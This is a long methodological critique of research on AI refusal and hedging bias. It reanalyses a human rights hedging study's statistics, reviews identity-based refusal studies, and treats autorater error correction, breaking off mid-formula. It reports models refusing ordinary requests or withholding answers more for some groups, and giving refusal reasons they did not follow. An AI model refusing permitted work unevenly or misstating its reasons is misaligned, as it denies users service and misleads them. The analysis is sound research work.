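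Suppose a model hedges *T* times across *K* identities. If identity makes no difference, each identity should get about *T*/*K* hedges. For each identity, chi-square takes the difference between the actual and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. (It does the same for responses without a hedge, but when hedges are rare that part is tiny.)

The most even result possible is for the *T* hedges to fall on *T* different identities. The *K* − *T* identities without a hedge then contribute *T*/*K* each, and those with one hedge contribute (1 − *T*/*K*)² ÷ (*T*/*K*) each. The total simplifies to:

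chi-square ≈ *K* − *T*

GPT-4.1 Mini is one such case. It hedged once each for the Basques and for people from North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Tonga, Benin, the United States and Palestine. The reported chi-square is 197.3. The formula gives 197 if the test covered 204 identities, and 204 also fits the statistics for other models. With 204 × 23 = 4,692 responses, V is √(197.3 ÷ 4,692), or 0.205, which matches the reported value.

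Hedges spread as evenly as possible across identities give a V of 0.205, which sounds like a modest association. If hedges fall at random among *K* identities, chi-square averages about *K* − 1. With 23*K* responses, V is then about 1/√23, or 0.21, almost regardless of the number of hedges. Javed and colleagues describe values between 0.2 and 0.3 as a low to moderate association, but chance alone produces values at the bottom of that range.

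Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, warns that V can have a large bias in finite samples and proposes a correction, which helps most when the table is large and the sample is small. With two outcomes, the correction amounts to subtracting (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) from V², where *N* is the number of responses, and taking the square root. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the corrected V is zero.

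The next table shows hedging in the six commercial models after this correction. The last column shows the corrected association between hedging and the question asked.

| | Chi-square for identity | V for identity, reported | V for identity, corrected | V for question, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 197.3 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 266.3 (printed as 240.8) | 0.238 | 0.12 | 0 |
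| GPT-4.1 | 249.2 | 0.230 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 240.8 | 0.227 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 452.9 | 0.310 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedges cluster around certain identities. The model hedged at least 90 times, but for only 59 of the 205 identities. It hedged on six of the 23 questions each for people from Cuba and Singapore, and on five each for Sahrawis and people from Palestine. The chi-square statistic is more than twice the value of about 203 expected by chance.

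Comparing models with one another, which the chi-square tests don't do, gives stronger evidence that identity matters. All six commercial models hedged for Palestine, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hedged for only seven and six identities. If each model's hedged identities had been drawn at random, the chance of any identity appearing in all six sets would have been less than 1 in 100,000. This overlap agrees with the high correlations between models in the first version of the study, but it doesn't show the cause. The same two autoraters labeled every model's responses, and the phrase in the prompt, which the results give as "Palestine State", may itself lead models to comment on statehood.

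### Is identity a better predictor than statelessness or conflict?

Javed and colleagues also calculated V for statelessness and for conflict level. Most of these values were below 0.1, while V for identity was about 0.2 or higher in every model. They took this as evidence of biases toward particular identities that broader group characteristics don't capture.

But anyone who knows that a question is about Kurds also knows that it is about a stateless people. Grouping the identities by statelessness can therefore only discard information. Chi-square for identity equals chi-square for statelessness plus a term for the differences between identities within each group. That term can't be negative, so V for identity can't be smaller than V for statelessness. The same is true of conflict level and of any other way of grouping the identities, even an arbitrary one such as the first letter of a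 country's name.

Chance alone also produces a much larger V for a factor with more categories:

| | Categories | V expected from chance alone | Reported V, commercial models, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | about 205 | 0.21 | 0.198 to 0.310 |
| Question | 23 | 0.07 | 0.060 to 0.565 |
| Conflict level | 4 | 0.03 | 0.017 to 0.048 |
| Statelessness | 2 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.18 |

Statelessness looks much more important when compared with the level expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to affirm a right 14 times, and eight of those responses were about stateless peoples: three about Catalans, two each about Basques and Baloch, and one about Kashmiris. The rate was 3.2 percent for the 11 stateless peoples and 0.13 percent for everyone else, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. The reported V is only 0.12 because V stays small when events are rare, even if they are concentrated in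 one group.

For those 14 responses, chi-square for identity is 336.7, about 134 more than expected by chance. Whether an identity is stateless accounts for about 73 of those 134 points, over half of what looked like an effect of individual identities. For Claude Opus 4.1's non-affirmation, it accounts for only about a third, so more of the effect may be specific to particular groups.

Some of these responses may have a reasonable explanation. Whether Catalans have a right to return to "their country" depends on which country that is, and Javed and colleagues note that questions about nationality and freedom can touch on separatism for stateless groups. They also report that some models strongly endorsed every right for some stateless peoples.

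The question asked isn't determined by identity, so its V can be larger or smaller than identity's. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it was larger for both non-affirmation (0.256 against 0.198) and simplified non-affirmation (0.565 against 0.203). After the correction for chance, the question also had a stronger association with hedging than identity did in three of the six commercial models. The claim that identity is the strongest predictor therefore holds for only some models.

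GDP needed a different test because it is a number, not a category. Countries where Mistral-7B or Claude Sonnet 4 failed to affirm a right differed significantly in GDP from other countries, but most models showed no such difference for hedging or non-affirmation.

### Misprinted statistics

Several of the published p-values don't match the chi-squares reported with them. With about 204 identities, a chi-square of 197.3 has a p-value of about 0.6, but the paper gives 0.059. The same misplaced decimal point seems to affect four other p-values in the main table, including 0.058 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's hedging. In the next column, a nearly identical chi-square has the correct p-value, 0.58. A reader who saw 0.058 could wrongly conclude that the result narrowly missed significance.

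One printed p-value is instead too high. For Claude Sonnet 4's simplified non-affirmation, chi-square is 407.9 and the printed p-value is 0.076, but the correct p-value is below one in a trillion.

A few chi-square values are also wrong. Claude Opus 4.1's value for non-affirmation is given as 266.3, the same as GPT-4.1's, but the reported V and the list of affected identities both imply about 380. Mistral-7B's value with the history wording is given as 1,274.9 but should evidently be 274.9.

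Correcting these errors does not change the main result. By the chi-square test, hedging still depends significantly on identity in four of seven models, and so does non-affirmation. For simplified non-affirmation, the number of models rises from four to five. A more serious problem is that the chi-square test may be the wrong test to use.

### A test that shuffles identities

The p-value of a chi-square test comes from a smooth curve that approximates the real probabilities. A common rule of thumb is to trust the approximation when the expected counts are at least five. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged only nine times across the 205 identities, so the expected number of hedges per identity was 0.04.

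A shuffling test, which statisticians call a permutation test, doesn't need the curve:

1. Measure how unevenly the hedges fall across identities, for example with chi-square.
2. For each question separately, deal its labels ("hedged" or "not hedged") out to the identities at random.
3. Measure the unevenness again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles at least as uneven as the real data.

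Shuffling within each question keeps the number of hedges on that question the same, so a right that draws many hedges, such as voting, still draws as many. Chi-square doesn't account for this. For example, with the "denied" wording, GPT-4.1's chi-square for hedging was 160.5, well below the 203 expected by chance. That value fits 45 hedges on 45 different identities, which would be very unlikely if the hedges were spread across many questions. Most of them probably came from one question, where each identity can get only one hedge. The chance value of 203 allows for repeated hedges on the same identity, which can't happen within one question.

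When a model hedges very few times, we can estimate roughly what shuffling would show. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged nine times across eight identities, including twice for people from Israel. The reported p-value is 0.036, but it would have been above 0.6 if the nine hedges had fallen on nine different identities.

Nine hedges form 36 pairs. The reported association with the question implies that six of these pairs share a question and so can't share an identity. Each of the other 30 pairs has a 1 in 204 chance of sharing an identity. The chance that at least one pair does is about 14 percent, so a repeated identity is no reason to suspect a bias.

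The same calculation gives about 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4's hedging, where the only repeat was for people from Palestine. It also gives 7 percent for GPT-4.1's non-affirmation, where the only repeat was for Catalans and the reported p-value is 0.0019. For GPT-4.1's hedging, the result is close to the usual 5 percent threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging would easily pass. It averaged about half a hedge per identity, and a random shuffle would very rarely give even one identity six hedges, let alone two identities. So only one of the four significant hedging results for the original questions is secure. Non-affirmation in the two Claude models would also pass.

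The history wording provides better evidence because it produced more hedges, so single repeats matter less, and because chi-square was at least 40 points above its chance level in all seven models. A researcher could also combine the models by shuffling the identities separately for each one and counting how often the same identity comes up in all of them. This would turn the rough calculation about Palestine into a proper test.

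### Repeated sampling and paraphrases

No test on these data could show whether the models would hedge on the same prompts again, because the larger study has only one response to each prompt and, at the default settings, a model can give a different response each time. If a model hedges half the time when asked whether Cubans should take part in elections, a single response is as likely to be labeled hedging as not. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that 23 responses are too few for claims about any one identity.

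Collecting 20 responses to each prompt, or about 95,000 per model, would let researchers estimate how often a model hedges on each prompt and distinguish prompts that always draw a hedge from those that drew one by chance. The shuffling test would have to move all 20 responses to a prompt together, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Treating them as independent would make the result look much more certain than it is.

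Repetition still wouldn't separate the effect of an identity from the effect of the words that name it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1 percent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, so they had no grounds to conclude that it was especially sensitive to gender. They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant once they compared the effects with those of paraphrases.

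Yang and colleagues still found a small but clear gender bias after comparison with paraphrases when they used the same method on a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies. For the human rights questions, a suitable baseline would be to swap "people from Singapore" for "Singaporeans". If that changed the hedging rate as much as swapping Singapore for Malaysia, the difference between the two countries would be very little evidence that the model treats them differently.

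### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 205-identity comparison on newer models. The closest follow-up is *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated them into other languages and sampled each open-ended response five times. They always called the affected group "people", so their results can't show differences between groups. Models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Economic, social and cultural rights are largely the ones that Javed and colleagues left out, so their 23 questions may understate how often models fail to endorse human rights.

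In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, on 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts judged 11 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 42 percent of Grok's to be contrary to the Declaration. The researchers didn't compare identities, and they worded the questions to leave little room for evasion, so the results are of little use for measuring hedging. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded only one question between them.

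In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also found differences between countries. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems that criticized leaders and governments in ten places, and repeated each prompt five times. The models refused 14 percent of requests about places where people can freely criticize the authorities, such as Chile and Japan, and 34 percent of those about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

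The gap varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent of requests about the first group and 24 percent about the second, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 1 percent and 30 percent. Taiwan was an exception among the freer places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, so the type of country didn't fully explain these refusals either. The requests were for criticism of governments, and a model could refuse them all and still firmly endorse the rights of the people who live there. But the refusals show that some models from 2026 still respond differently depending on the country in the prompt. The Oversight Board also found models with no such gap, so a newer model may or may not match the 2025 results.

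## What have other studies found when they counted refusals and hedges by group?

Javed and colleagues varied only the people a question was about. Other researchers have varied the person asking or the person a model impersonates, and most counted refusals instead of hedges. The rates they report for individual groups range from zero to 75 percent. Much of that range comes from the choice of model, the task and the definition of a refusal, so comparing groups within one study is more informative than comparing rates between studies.

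### Users who state or signal an identity

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found no refusals in their career-advice study, including partial ones such as deflections and safety disclaimers. They tested GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with eight descriptions of the user, which combined age, gender and whether the user was US-born or an immigrant, and sent 30 requests with each.

They then counted matches to a list of 18 hedging words and phrases. These are the averages for each description:

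| | GPT-4, US-born user | GPT-4, immigrant user | Llama, US-born user | Llama, immigrant user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Older men | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Younger women | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Younger men | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 hedged more with younger users, mainly because of its high scores for younger men. Llama's averages for younger and older users were almost the same.

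The paper describes these figures as hedges per 100 words, but all 16 are multiples of one thirtieth, as averages of whole numbers over 30 responses would be. They are therefore probably hedges per response, and a typical response had about 150 words. If so, GPT-4 used 23 hedges in its 30 responses to younger immigrant men and 12 in its 30 responses to older US-born women. The difference is about one hedge in every three responses, which few users would notice.

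The difference could also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.033, and the p-value for younger US-born men against the same women was 0.012. But the researchers compared all 28 pairs of descriptions on each measure without correcting for the number of tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.002. The researchers call their results hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

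Models have refused factual questions at different rates depending on the user's stated identity. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and recorded correct answers and refusals. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate for users who were less educated, had weaker English or came from outside the United States, and withheld information from them more often. These refusals clearly disadvantaged users, because the questions had correct answers.

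Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but many reveal something about their background through how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested the two signals separately. It gave two small models about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user began by saying that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, he gave no description, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English. The unfinished sentences were the same in every version.

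Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-3-12B, each based on 2,201 prompts:

| | Identity stated | No identity stated |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (AAVE) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singlish) |

The AAVE result doesn't support the "dialect jailbreak" the researchers describe, in which dialect gets a user past the model's safety training. Gemma refused slightly more often after an AAVE instruction than after a standard English one, so the low rate in the AAVE row comes from leaving out the self-description. Singlish did lower refusals, but the researchers used only one Singlish instruction, and another wording might have given a different rate.

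The self-description also included the user's gender and job, and no version of the prompt gave those without also giving a race or nationality. The 16-point difference between the two White conditions therefore can't be attributed to race. The best evidence about race is in the first column, where changing only the word "White" to "Black" raised the refusal rate by 8 points.

In the researchers' regression, the odds of a refusal were about four times as high for a Black user as for a White one. This estimate applies to one prompt at a time and is large partly because prompts differed so much in how likely they were to draw a refusal. Across all prompts together, the odds were 56 percent higher, which is still a substantial gap, though smaller than the paper's headline figure suggests.

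Nearly all of Gemma's refusals (1,705 of 1,743) were "soft" ones, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Gemma asked Black users more often, and although asking is a fairly natural response to half a sentence, the researchers point out that the prompts were equally incomplete whoever sent them. A conventional count of only explicit refusals would not have shown this gap. The totals would have been 15 for White users who stated their identity, 7 for Black users and 6 for Singaporeans, which are too small to show that White users fared worse.

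### People a question or picture is about

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) took 800 requests for harmful content about an unspecified group and inserted each of 41 groups: 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations. It tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini with its safety filter both on and off. Because refusing is the right response to a harmful request, a low refusal rate in this study means that a group gets less protection.

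One study sorted responses into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, in which the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical reservation. Among nationalities, every model had some of its lowest refusal rates for requests targeting Americans, Canadians and French people, and one of its three highest for requests targeting Mexicans. Among religions, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims and lowest for Taoists. Models generally refused more requests about transgender people than about men or women, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

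The differences Khorramrouz and Levy report between nationalities are too large for chance to explain. Their chi-squares imply Cramér's V values between 0.16 and 0.23, while chance alone would produce about 0.03 with 800 responses per nationality. Most of these values would have been unremarkable in the human rights study, where chance alone produced about 0.21 because there were only 23 responses per identity.

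Turning on Gemini's safety filter hardly changed the overall mix of responses, but chi-square for nationality nearly doubled, from 839 to 1,615. Gemini may treat groups less evenly with the filter on, although the researchers ran each version only once.

The researchers also tested combinations of groups. In GPT-4o and Llama, the refusal rate for men of a frequently refused nationality or religion typically fell between the rate for men and the rate for that nationality or religion. But when the researchers combined a rarely refused nationality or religion with a transgender identity, the rate often rose to about the level for transgender people in general. Auditors therefore can't predict the refusal rate for every combination by testing one attribute at a time.

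Pictures can identify a group without the prompt naming it. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) showed six models pictures of people from five groups and asked the same questions about each. It used ten pictures and ten questions per group, and collected ten responses to each pairing of picture and question. Four models refused at most 2.2 percent of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of questions about Asian people and 35.4 percent of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of questions about Asian people and 49.1 percent of those about Middle Eastern people.

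Some of these refusals may have been sensible, because one question asked what positive qualities the model could observe in the person, and a photograph shows little about character. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the four models that rarely refused, often inferred personality from people's appearance, which is hardly better than refusing. But the limits of a photograph do not justify refusing more often for one group than for another, and the gap also appeared on questions about things visible in the picture.

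The thousand responses per group came from only ten computer-generated pictures, which also differed in things like background and lighting. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with ten real photographs per group, and the gap persisted in both models. The gap is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first set of pictures, though the exact rates could easily change with another set.

Researchers at the Oversight Board also asked the same models whether people should support or protest against each government and its leader. The models often refused to give an opinion. Their refusal rates on these questions didn't differ significantly between places that allow criticism and places that restrict it, whereas their refusal rates for flyers and poems criticizing governments did.

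The opinions did differ. Models were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow criticism, and more likely to advise against protesting in places that restrict it, often because of the legal risk or physical danger. That may be good advice for someone who lives there. But a researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models treated both kinds of government alike.

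The reasons models gave for refusing to write flyers were unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when the request was about Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's president, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. A researcher who classified refusals by their stated reasons would have recorded a rule that these models didn't follow.

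Answer format can change results as much as the type of request. Samway and colleagues had models judge restrictions on human rights both with a rating from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and in a paragraph, which a judge model placed on the same scale. They also collected ratings from four people on 20 of the scenarios. No model's ratings differed significantly from the people's, but nine of eleven models differed significantly in their paragraphs, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than the people did. The study didn't compare groups, so it can't show whether format changes the gaps between them.

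The rating format can also hide refusals. For models whose next-word probabilities were available, the researchers took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 and rescaled them to add up to 100 percent. Like a forced-choice survey question, this method produces a rating even when the model would almost certainly have refused, so any difference in refusal rates between groups would disappear from the data.

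The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused more than half the time, so they used GPT-4.1.

### Simulated personas

Sharma and colleagues had six models fill in the 20-item abortion stigma scale as each of 627 personas, three times per persona. Five models never refused, but Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 9 percent of its runs. It refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas (17.1 percent) and all three times for 17 (2.7 percent).

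Those refusals were concentrated on certain personas. If they had been distributed at random, about 25 percent of personas would have received at least one, and probably none would have received three. The table shows the share of each group that Llama refused at least once.

| Age | | Race or ethnicity | | Education | | Religiosity | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 60.0% | White | 8.1% | Less than high school | 61.2% | Not at all | 24.0% |
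| 19–24 | 6.6% | Hispanic | 13.1% | High school | 34.8% | Somewhat | 7.8% |
| 25–29 | 14.7% | Black | 17.6% | Some college | 4.2% | Very | 42.6% |
| 30–39 | 15.2% | Asian or Pacific Islander | 25.0% | College degree | 17.3% | | |
| 40 and over | 34.2% | Other | 75.0% | | | | |

Some of the highest rates come from small groups, including the 35 personas aged 15 to 18 and the 40 whose race was "Other". The groups also overlap. At least 28 of the 35 youngest personas had a high school education or less, because the researchers allowed no college graduates and at most seven people with some college in that age group. The high rates for young and less educated personas therefore come partly from the same personas, and the table can't show which attribute led to the refusals. Age mattered in at least some cases, because Llama sometimes wrote that it couldn't respond to a request involving a minor.

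Of all these studies, this one comes closest to measuring survey nonresponse. Each persona stands in for a respondent, the questionnaire has fixed answers, and a refusal leaves a score missing. The outcome here is the stigma score, whereas in studies of models refusing users, the outcome is the refusal itself. Sharma and colleagues dropped the 17 personas with no valid answers, which could distort a comparison of stigma scores between groups in the same way as dropping "don't knows" from a survey.

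Llama refused the whole questionnaire, though, and not single questions. In survey terms, that is closer to unit nonresponse than to item nonresponse.

The comparison fails in two other ways. First, the personas matched the makeup of 627 women who had already taken part in a survey with this scale. A faithful simulation of those women would have produced no outright refusals, so every refusal was an error. Second, 90 of the 107 personas that drew a refusal also produced valid answers in another run, whereas a pollster rarely learns what a person who refused would have said. The researchers averaged the valid runs for each persona, which assumes that the refused runs would have produced similar scores.

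The group differences in Llama's refusals only partly resemble those in human surveys, so its refusal rates can't be used to predict who would decline a real survey. Less educated people say "don't know" more often, and Llama refused the least educated personas most often. But it refused college graduates four times as often as people with some college. It also refused personas aged 40 and over more often than any other age group except the youngest, while older Americans were less likely than younger ones to say "don't know" in the surveys that Yildirim and Bulut analyzed.

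### Agreement, conflict and definitions

On harmless tasks, most models rarely refused anyone. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, all small models with public weights. Other small models refused rarely or never on the same tasks, so size alone doesn't explain the refusals. Refusal rates usually differed more between models than between groups, and an audit of one model is a poor guide to another.

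Several of the models that did refuse did so more often when a prompt mentioned a marginalized group. Gemma refused Black users more often than White users, which gave Black users worse service. The models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested refused harmful requests about Mexicans, Jews and Muslims more often than those about Americans or Christians, which gave the first three groups more protection. Whether a high refusal rate harms a group therefore depends on whether its members are the users or the subject of the request, and on what the user asked for.

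Other results differ on which groups fare worse. Gemma refused Black users most, but Qwen2-VL refused least when the picture showed a Black person. Users from outside the United States fared worse in the study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, while Gemma refused self-described Singaporeans slightly less often than self-described White users. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict one another. Finding out whether a model is consistently more cautious about a group would require testing that group in all three roles on the same model.

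Some differences between studies come from definitions alone. The table shows how the overall refusal rate changes when the same responses are counted in two ways.

| Model and task | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, unfinished sentences | 13.2%, including requests for clarification | 0.3%, explicit refusals only |
| Qwen2-VL, pictures of people | 40.3%, including empty responses and safety disclaimers | 10.4%, explicit refusals only |
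| Phi-3.5-Vision, pictures of people | 57.4%, including empty responses and safety disclaimers | 37.2%, explicit refusals only |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas | 17.1%, refused in at least one of three runs | 2.7%, refused in all three runs |

Qwen2-VL refused about three times as often as Gemma by the broad definition and about 36 times as often by the narrow one. The rate for personas under the broad definition also rises with the number of runs, just as prevalence in the human rights study rose with the number of questions.

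Disclaimers cause the most confusion because researchers disagree about whether to count them as refusals or hedges. Liao and colleagues count safety disclaimers as refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy count a response with a disclaimer as a partial refusal if the model also does what the user asked. Javed and colleagues would count such a response as a hedge only if it brought up an opposing view. A model that added a disclaimer to every answer about one group could therefore have a high refusal rate for that group in one study and no measurable gap between groups in another.

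## Can classifier errors create or hide a difference between groups?

An autorater that makes more mistakes on responses about one group than about another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference, even if it labels nearly every response correctly. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. They have known since the 1950s that a screening test that works less well in one population can make a disease look more common there.

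An autorater can easily misclassify background information as hedging. For example, a response about a group's right to vote may describe a country's election law or its history without raising any opposing view. If the autorater labels this as hedging, and models add more such background for some groups than for others, those groups will seem to get more hedging.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

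Two numbers describe an autorater's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real hedges that it flags, and specificity is the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. If a share *t* of responses really hedge, the autorater flags some of those correctly and some of the rest by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

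Suppose a model hedges in 2 percent of its responses about people from Northport, the invented town from earlier, and at the same rate in its responses about people from neighboring Eastbrook. The responses about Eastbrook contain more legal and historical context, so the autorater wrongly labels more of them as hedging.

| | Northport | Eastbrook |
|---|---|---|
| True hedging rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
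| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Real hedges flagged, as a share of all responses | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| False positives, as a share of all responses | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| **Observed hedging rate** | **2.8%** | **5.7%** |

The model seems to hedge twice as often about Eastbrook, but more than two thirds of the autorater's flags for Eastbrook are false. The autorater still labels about 97 percent of all responses correctly.

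The same errors can hide a real gap. If the model really hedged in 5 percent of its responses about Northport and 2 percent of those about Eastbrook, the observed rates would be 5.5 and 5.7 percent. An autorater with the same sensitivity and specificity for both towns could not create a gap, but it would make a real one look smaller.

When a behavior is rare, specificity affects the observed rate far more than sensitivity does, because nearly every response lacks the behavior and could be a false positive. Cutting the sensitivity for one town from 0.90 to 0.60 would lower its observed rate by only 0.6 points, whereas cutting the specificity from 0.99 to 0.96 would raise it by 2.9. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from Pinterest, where a language model labels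 samples of content every day. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labeler's false-positive rate is also 0.1 percent, about half of the violations it reports are false.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A researcher who knows the autorater's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for *t*:

*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags real hedges and other responses at the same rate.

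For Northport, the correction gives (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0178 / 0.89, which is 2 percent. For Eastbrook, it gives 0.0172 / 0.86, which is also 2 percent, so the correction removes the false gap.

But researchers often estimate one specificity from a mixed sample of responses. Here that would be about 0.975, the average for the two towns, and the corrected rates would be 0.3 percent for Northport and 3.7 percent for Eastbrook. The false gap would grow from 2.9 points to 3.4. A pooled correction always widens the measured gap, even when the gap is false, because it subtracts the same allowance for false positives from both groups, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by *J*, which is less than 1.

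Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from one autorater, Mistral Large, made it seem 12.7 points less accurate. The autorater was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* was 0.09), and did better with Qwen's (0.38). Fiedler then corrected both models with a single pair of error rates, which divided the raw gap by the autorater's *J* for Qwen and made Gemma seem 33 points less accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points.

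Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but the interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favor to 53 in Gemma's, because dividing by a small *J* magnifies chance errors. The correction is useful only if the autorater is fairly good and the researcher has plenty of human labels for each group.

As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct their published rates for classifier errors only once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a study that finds hedging in 2 percent of responses, the threshold would be a false-positive rate of about 0.2 percent.

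### Hedging labels in the human rights study

Javed and colleagues checked their autorater instructions against human judgment. Two of the researchers rated 40 responses from each of the seven models, 280 in all, with the identities redacted. They used these ratings to write the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings then matched the human ratings more than 90 percent of the time.

The autorater's agreement with humans on 280 responses is weak evidence that the published hedging rates are accurate. At those rates, 280 randomly chosen responses would contain only one or two hedges, so a program that labeled everything "not hedging" would agree with the humans more than 99 percent of the time while missing every hedge. The same responses were used to write and test the instructions, which tends to make agreement higher than it would be on new responses. The published labels also came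 from two other autoraters.

The check also provides almost no evidence about particular groups, since it covered between one and two responses per identity. Even 40 responses about a single identity would not be enough, because an autorater that made no false positives on them could still easily have a true false-positive rate as high as 7 percent.

The low hedging rates limit how common false positives can be, because false positives are counted in the observed rate. GPT-4.1 Mini's observed rate was 0.15 percent, so the autoraters' false-positive rate on its responses must have been about 0.15 percent or less. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is around 2 percent. Specificity for all identities together therefore can't have been as low as 0.96, the value in the Eastbrook example.

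The false-positive rate could be much higher for a single identity than for all identities together. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's six hedging labels for people from Cuba were all legal or historical context, the false-positive rate for Cuba would be 6 in 23, or 26 percent, even though the rate for all identities stayed below 2 percent. Practical or legal context made up 67 percent of the responses the researchers classed as non-hedging. The autoraters had to distinguish it from a hint at an opposing view, which does count as hedging, and the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a response that says voting in a country is "restricted in practice" might be either.

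The chi-square and shuffling tests discussed earlier can't detect this problem. They can show that hedging labels cluster around certain identities, but context mislabeled as hedging would cluster too.

### Requiring two autoraters to agree

Javed and colleagues counted only the hedges that both autoraters flagged, which reduces false positives but misses more real hedges. Suppose each autorater has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96. Requiring agreement raises specificity to 0.998 and lowers sensitivity to 0.81 if their mistakes are unrelated, but changes nothing if they always make the same mistakes. The mistakes of two language models that follow the same instructions probably fall somewhere in between.

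For rare behaviors, giving up some sensitivity for specificity is usually worthwhile, but it can remove many cases. The two autoraters agreed about hedging on 96.8 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, the lowest rate among the seven models. That leaves about 150 responses that only one autorater flagged, compared with about 90 or 100 that both flagged. Counting responses with a single flag would have raised the model's hedging rate from 2 percent to about 5. Without human labels for those 150 responses, we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, or whether the discarded flags were mainly for certain identities.

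One of the autoraters, GPT-4.1 Mini, also labeled its own responses. Other research has found that language models tend to favor their own output, which is a reason to choose autoraters that are not among the models being studied.

### Asking the same autorater again

Researchers sometimes run one autorater several times on each response and take the majority label. This helps only if the autorater's mistakes vary from one run to the next. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per answer with each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all.

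The models mostly repeated themselves. The value of *N* repeated judgments, measured in independent ones, is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

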